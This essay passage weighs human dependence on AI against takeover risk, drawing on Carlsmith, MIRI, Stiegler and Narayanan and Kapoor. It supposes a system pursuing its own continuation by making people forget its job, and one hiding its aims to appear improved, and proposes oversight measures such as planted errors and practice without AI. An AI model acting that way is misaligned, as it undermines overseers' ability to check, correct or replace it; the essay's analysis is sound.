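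But the reliability of AI is in dispute. An accountant can trust a calculator because its errors are rare and unlikely to serve anyone's purpose. A reviewer who relies on one AI to judge another needs a reason to think that the judging AI isn't compromised or prone to the same mistakes. She can't get that reason by asking it, so somebody must still be able to check a sample of the work independently.

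Dependence would mostly affect Carlsmith's fourth and fifth premises, about whether systems do serious harm and whether people can contain it. Raising the fifth from 40% to 50% would lift his total from 5.1% to 6.4%. Dependence could also affect the third, about how hard it is to build safe systems, because developers train AI partly on people's ratings. Raters who can't tell a correct answer from a plausible one will reward plausible ones, and the system will learn to produce them. None of this would make a system seek power. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) use the term "existential risk factor" for something that isn't a catastrophe itself but makes one more likely or leaves us less able to respond. They write about power and information rather than skill, but lost skill fits the definition well.

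Misalignment can also lead to dependence. A system with the goal of staying in operation would have a reason to make itself hard to replace, and it could do so legally and with little effort by encouraging people to forget how to do its job. A company selling the system has the same incentive, so an outside observer might not be able to tell whether the dependence came from the system's strategy or the company's.

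Organisations can resist losing control without settling whether the threat is takeover or dependence. Airport security staff are sometimes shown false images of weapons among the real X-ray scans, which keeps them alert and reveals who is missing things. Firms could plant known errors in an AI system's work in the same way, and occasionally have people do part of the work themselves.

### When there may be no second dose

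Alombert wants a "clinic" for digital technology that studies what products do to people and looks for therapeutic alternatives when the effects are toxic. Doctors often work this way when they prescribe a drug, watch the patient, and change the dose. In MIRI's version of the takeover argument, the toxic effect would leave people unable to change anything.

A follower of Stiegler can reply that pharmacology already deals with deadly doses. The useful dose of the heart drug digoxin is not far below the lethal one, and doctors manage this by starting low and measuring. They can do so because the drug has already harmed animals and earlier patients. Humanity has no earlier cases to learn from, but weaker AI systems might serve the same purpose as the animals. The reply therefore depends on whether weaker systems reveal the faults of stronger ones, which Carlsmith and MIRI dispute. The incidents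 of 2026 support Carlsmith up to a point, but they can't show that the most dangerous faults also appear early, because a system that had learned to hide its aims would look like an improvement.

A pharmacological critic could also say that the right dose of some technologies is zero. Alombert already opposes developing general AI on other grounds. She could strengthen her case by adding that a mistake might be irreversible, without taking any view on whether machines think. But she would have to treat superintelligence as a possible poison, so she could no longer dismiss the people who fear it by calling it a myth.

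Stiegler also treats some loss as irreversible, since that is part of the definition of proletarianisation. A society, though, rarely loses a skill for good. The carpenters who rebuilt Notre-Dame's roof after the 2019 fire shaped its oak beams with axes, using a craft that enthusiasts had revived. People can revive a skill as long as they have records, examples and time to try. But they can't do it in an afternoon, when a system they depend on has just begun to behave strangely.

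Kulveit and colleagues' scenario lies between these cases. People are alive, and might even be comfortable, but someone else controls the remedies. Pharmacology could explain much about their condition but would provide no means of changing it.

Dupuy condemns even the possession of nuclear weapons, so he would probably reject the pharmacological search for a healthy relationship with a technology that can end the world. His method of treating the disaster as a fixed part of our future would give people a reason to act before anyone builds a superintelligence, as the takeover argument demands.

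The method works less well for dependence. A nuclear war would start on a particular day, and people can picture its aftermath. It is much harder to dread the year in which the last competent reviewer retires, and there will be no near misses to keep the fear alive. Illich's idea of institutions that defeat their own purposes is more helpful here, and it would apply to a tool for thinking that left people less able to think.

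Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the idea of a single decisive attempt. They expect capable systems to spread slowly enough that the first failures will be limited, and they recommend resilience so that people can always try again after a failure.

This is the most reassuring of the replies if they are right about the speed. But slow diffusion also gives skills more time to erode. Electricity took forty years to spread, which is roughly a working life. If AI took as long, almost everybody in a hospital or control room, including the teachers, would by then have trained with AI from the start.

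Narayanan and Kapoor could accept this without changing their general view, by counting the ability to work without AI as part of resilience. Airlines make pilots practise flying by hand, even though the autopilot does most of the flying, so that they can take over if it fails. Regulators could ask hospitals, electricity grid operators and AI companies to have their staff practise working without AI, and test whether they can.
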